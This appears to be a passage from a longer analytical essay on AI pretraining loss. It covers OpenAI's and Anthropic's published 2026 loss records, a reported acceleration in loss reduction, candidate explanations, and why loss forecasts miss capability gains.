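The loss formula also predicts how good a model will be, and until recently outsiders had almost nothing from the leading closed developers to test that against. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining losses of the company's base models back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers use the measure to agree on safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied in December with Anthropic's losses. (He is also the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper.)

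OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity on code from its own codebase. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each correct next token, averaged over all the tokens. GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct next token, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47%.

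The table below combines Pachocki's figures for the two oldest OpenAI models with the values in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on both records. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different data, so losses can be compared only within each company.

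| Model | Year | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI internal model, November | 2026 | 0.732 | – |
| Claude 1 | 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
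| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November | 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The evaluation organisation METR fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's record of 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out the internal model. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of between four and ten times.

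Standard scaling laws would suggest the opposite. When a developer splits compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the reducible loss (the part above the floor E) is proportional to C^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α+β). The corrected Chinchilla exponents make γ about 0.178. If compute grows fivefold a year, the reducible loss shrinks by a quarter each year, so each year's fall is three quarters as large as the last. A forecaster who applied the formula with fixed constants and steady compute growth would have expected OpenAI's curve to flatten in 2026.

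### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

One candidate is a jump in compute. The formula gives some idea of how large the jump would have to be, although its exponents come from general text and may not suit OpenAI's code. OpenAI's loss was near 0.90 for most of the period before the break. Getting from there to 0.761 takes this much more compute, depending on the floor:

| Assumed floor E | Increase in compute |
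|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 11 times |
| 0.6 | 33 times |
| 0.7 | 780 times |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the loss floor for this code, so an outsider can't rule compute in or out from the loss figures alone. At fivefold growth a year, pretraining compute would increase only 3.3 times in the nine months after February. A developer that had kept it flat for the two years before February, then caught up with the trend during those nine months, would have increased it about 80-fold.

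Something like this may have happened. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the break coincides with a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could combine the research it had accumulated and then use compute for which it had lacked a working method. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months after Spud, enough time for a large training run of three or four months. gw isn't certain of this explanation but treats it as the leading one.

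If gw is right, the seven-fold figure is a poor basis for a forecast, because the slow years would understate OpenAI's normal rate of progress and the fast months would overstate it. A single line across both periods, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2, falls by roughly 0.06 a year.

Better algorithms and data are a more lasting explanation, and there is good evidence of large gains outside OpenAI. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the coding-model company matched the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 50 times less compute, roughly half of what GPT-3 took. It then scaled up tenfold, for about $4 million, and beat all public open-weight base models on perplexity. By Magic's own scaling curves, the same result would have cost more than $100 million with DeepSeek's methods. A forecaster who relied on DeepSeek's compute alone would have missed this efficiency gain.

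The speed-up could also be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the researcher Toby Ord's worry that the measurement method produced the shape of the graph. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI describes the held-out dataset as small. Contamination is less clearly a problem, since the machine-learning company Weights & Biases reports, in an account of GPT-4.5's development, that OpenAI deliberately keeps its internal code out of the training mix.

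The tokenizer is another possible source of error. OpenAI adopted a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for it. The new vocabulary's longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected loss per token would make GPT-4o look worse than it was. If each new token held 5% more code, a model that predicted code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That would hide some of the progress between 2023 and 2024 and exaggerate the later break, but it would not produce a fall of 0.14 among models that share the newer tokenizer.

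Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code would make them look better than they are. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all of it written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and switching between them hardly changed his results. This suggests that testing on code rather than other text matters little for open-weight models. OpenAI may have shifted its training mix towards code much more sharply, so the objection could still apply to its models.

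Anthropic's record offers a separate comparison because it comes from another company and other data. The loss of Anthropic's models fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude Mythos Preview (loss 0.250) in April 2026. It then fell by 0.043 a year, about twice as fast, until the internal model of November. Half of that later fall comes from unreleased models, which METR left out of its fit for OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR also sees a less distinct speed-up at Anthropic and attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's flatter curve before 2026.

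A doubling at Anthropic and a sevenfold change at OpenAI are roughly what gw's account would predict. Pretraining probably sped up across the leading developers in 2026, and a backlog at OpenAI probably made its break look much larger. There is too little evidence to tell how much of the rest came from algorithms, data or compute.

### Forecasts of loss and forecasts of capability

Kaplan values loss as a research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit on development, but two of his objections matter just as much for forecasting.

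Loss excludes whatever reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores are 127 and 149, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 and a lower score as well. At Anthropic, three successive Sonnet models had the same loss of 0.279 while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. (The scores flatter Anthropic slightly, because it tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.)

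Ivanov estimated the size of this gap for open-weight models. He fitted a linear formula to predict a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would therefore have missed about half of the progress in those models (95% interval 35% to 75%).

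METR found no break in Epoch AI's capability index, or in its own, to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers suggested in December that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. Progress in that skill could raise benchmark scores with little change in the loss, so the earlier years may have been less stagnant than the loss curve suggests.

Kaplan also objects that developers can easily change the loss without changing the finished product. They can make the loss worse by lowering the learning rate differently at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, or formatting the test text in an unfamiliar way, and still have an equally capable model after reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries that developers subject to a limit would do this to stay below it. Other developers could make the same changes for ordinary technical reasons, and an outsider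 would have trouble telling the resulting bump in the curve from the effect of a change in data or model size.

### Why old fitted constants mislead

A fitted loss formula describes one training recipe and one dataset. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much both have changed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public dataset, from OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens to the far larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of recipes and datasets with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because the training data varied, they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss.

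At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave 12.0 times the compute efficiency of the 2019 data, so a model could reach the same score with a twelfth of the compute. Newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding the separate effects of data and recipe accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two gains gives a combined gain of about 44-fold.

A forecaster who keeps the 2019 constants would overestimate the compute needed for a given result by that factor. With a γ of 0.178, a 44-fold gain in compute efficiency would halve the reducible loss. Under the old formula, the same improvement would require much more compute.

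The effect on the best ratio of tokens to parameters is harder to predict. By the rule given earlier for synthetic text, if each token is worth q ordinary ones, the optimum for a dense model is 20/q tokens per parameter. Making tokens q times as valuable has the same effect as multiplying compute by q, so a 12-fold efficiency gain from data would lower the optimum to about 1.7. If better recipes instead made each parameter worth 3.7 old ones, the optimum would rise to 74. With both changes, it would be about 6.

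None of these numbers is a good estimate of the current optimum. Measurements on filtered web text gave 10 to 12, well above 1.7. Better data can also raise benchmark scores in ways the formula doesn't cover, for instance by including more text that resembles the questions. But the calculation shows that knowing the size of an efficiency gain, even a very large one, isn't enough to tell whether the best ratio rose or fell. A team would have to vary model size and data again with the new recipe to find out.

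The 12.0 and 3.7 may not hold at larger scales either. Patel and Han think that small models benefit most from careful filtering because they can store so little, whereas mediocre text does less harm to a large model. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it for dozens of epochs. They also argue that model research, such as mixtures of experts and faster methods of computing attention, was valuable mainly because it made large training runs possible. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP captures little of that value. Both points suggest that the balance between data and models is more even at the frontier than in these experiments.

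### Whether the loss records reveal the ratio

OpenAI and Anthropic both plotted loss against date, with no axis for parameters, tokens or compute. Raschka wrote that he would still like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute. The records can test forecasts of loss, but they can't confirm either company's tokens-per-parameter ratio, because many combinations of model size and data give the same loss. In the earlier example of serving costs, five models with identical predicted losses had between 20 and 521 tokens per parameter.

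The reported losses of GPT-4 and GPT-4o differ by less than 1%, before any correction for the tokenizer. If Erdil's estimates of their sizes are right, GPT-4o had about a ninth of GPT-4's total parameters. OpenAI could have made up for the smaller size with more tokens, better data or a better training recipe, and each would imply a different number of tokens per parameter.

机器之心 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. This limits the product of their parameters and tokens. The 2022 projection for a trillion-parameter model required more compute than that. Reiner Pope's guess for the leading closed models, 100 billion active parameters and 200 trillion tokens, also implies slightly more, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining alone. His figures are therefore probably too high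 for most of Anthropic's models.

The compute limit does not determine the ratio of tokens to active parameters. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a ratio of 20 would mean about 910 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens. A ratio of 700, near that of the open-weight flagships, would mean 154 billion parameters and 108 trillion tokens, and a ratio of 2,000 would mean 91 billion parameters and 183 trillion tokens. All three combinations are consistent with both the compute limit and Anthropic's statement to the European Union that it trained Claude Opus 5 on more than 10 trillion tokens.
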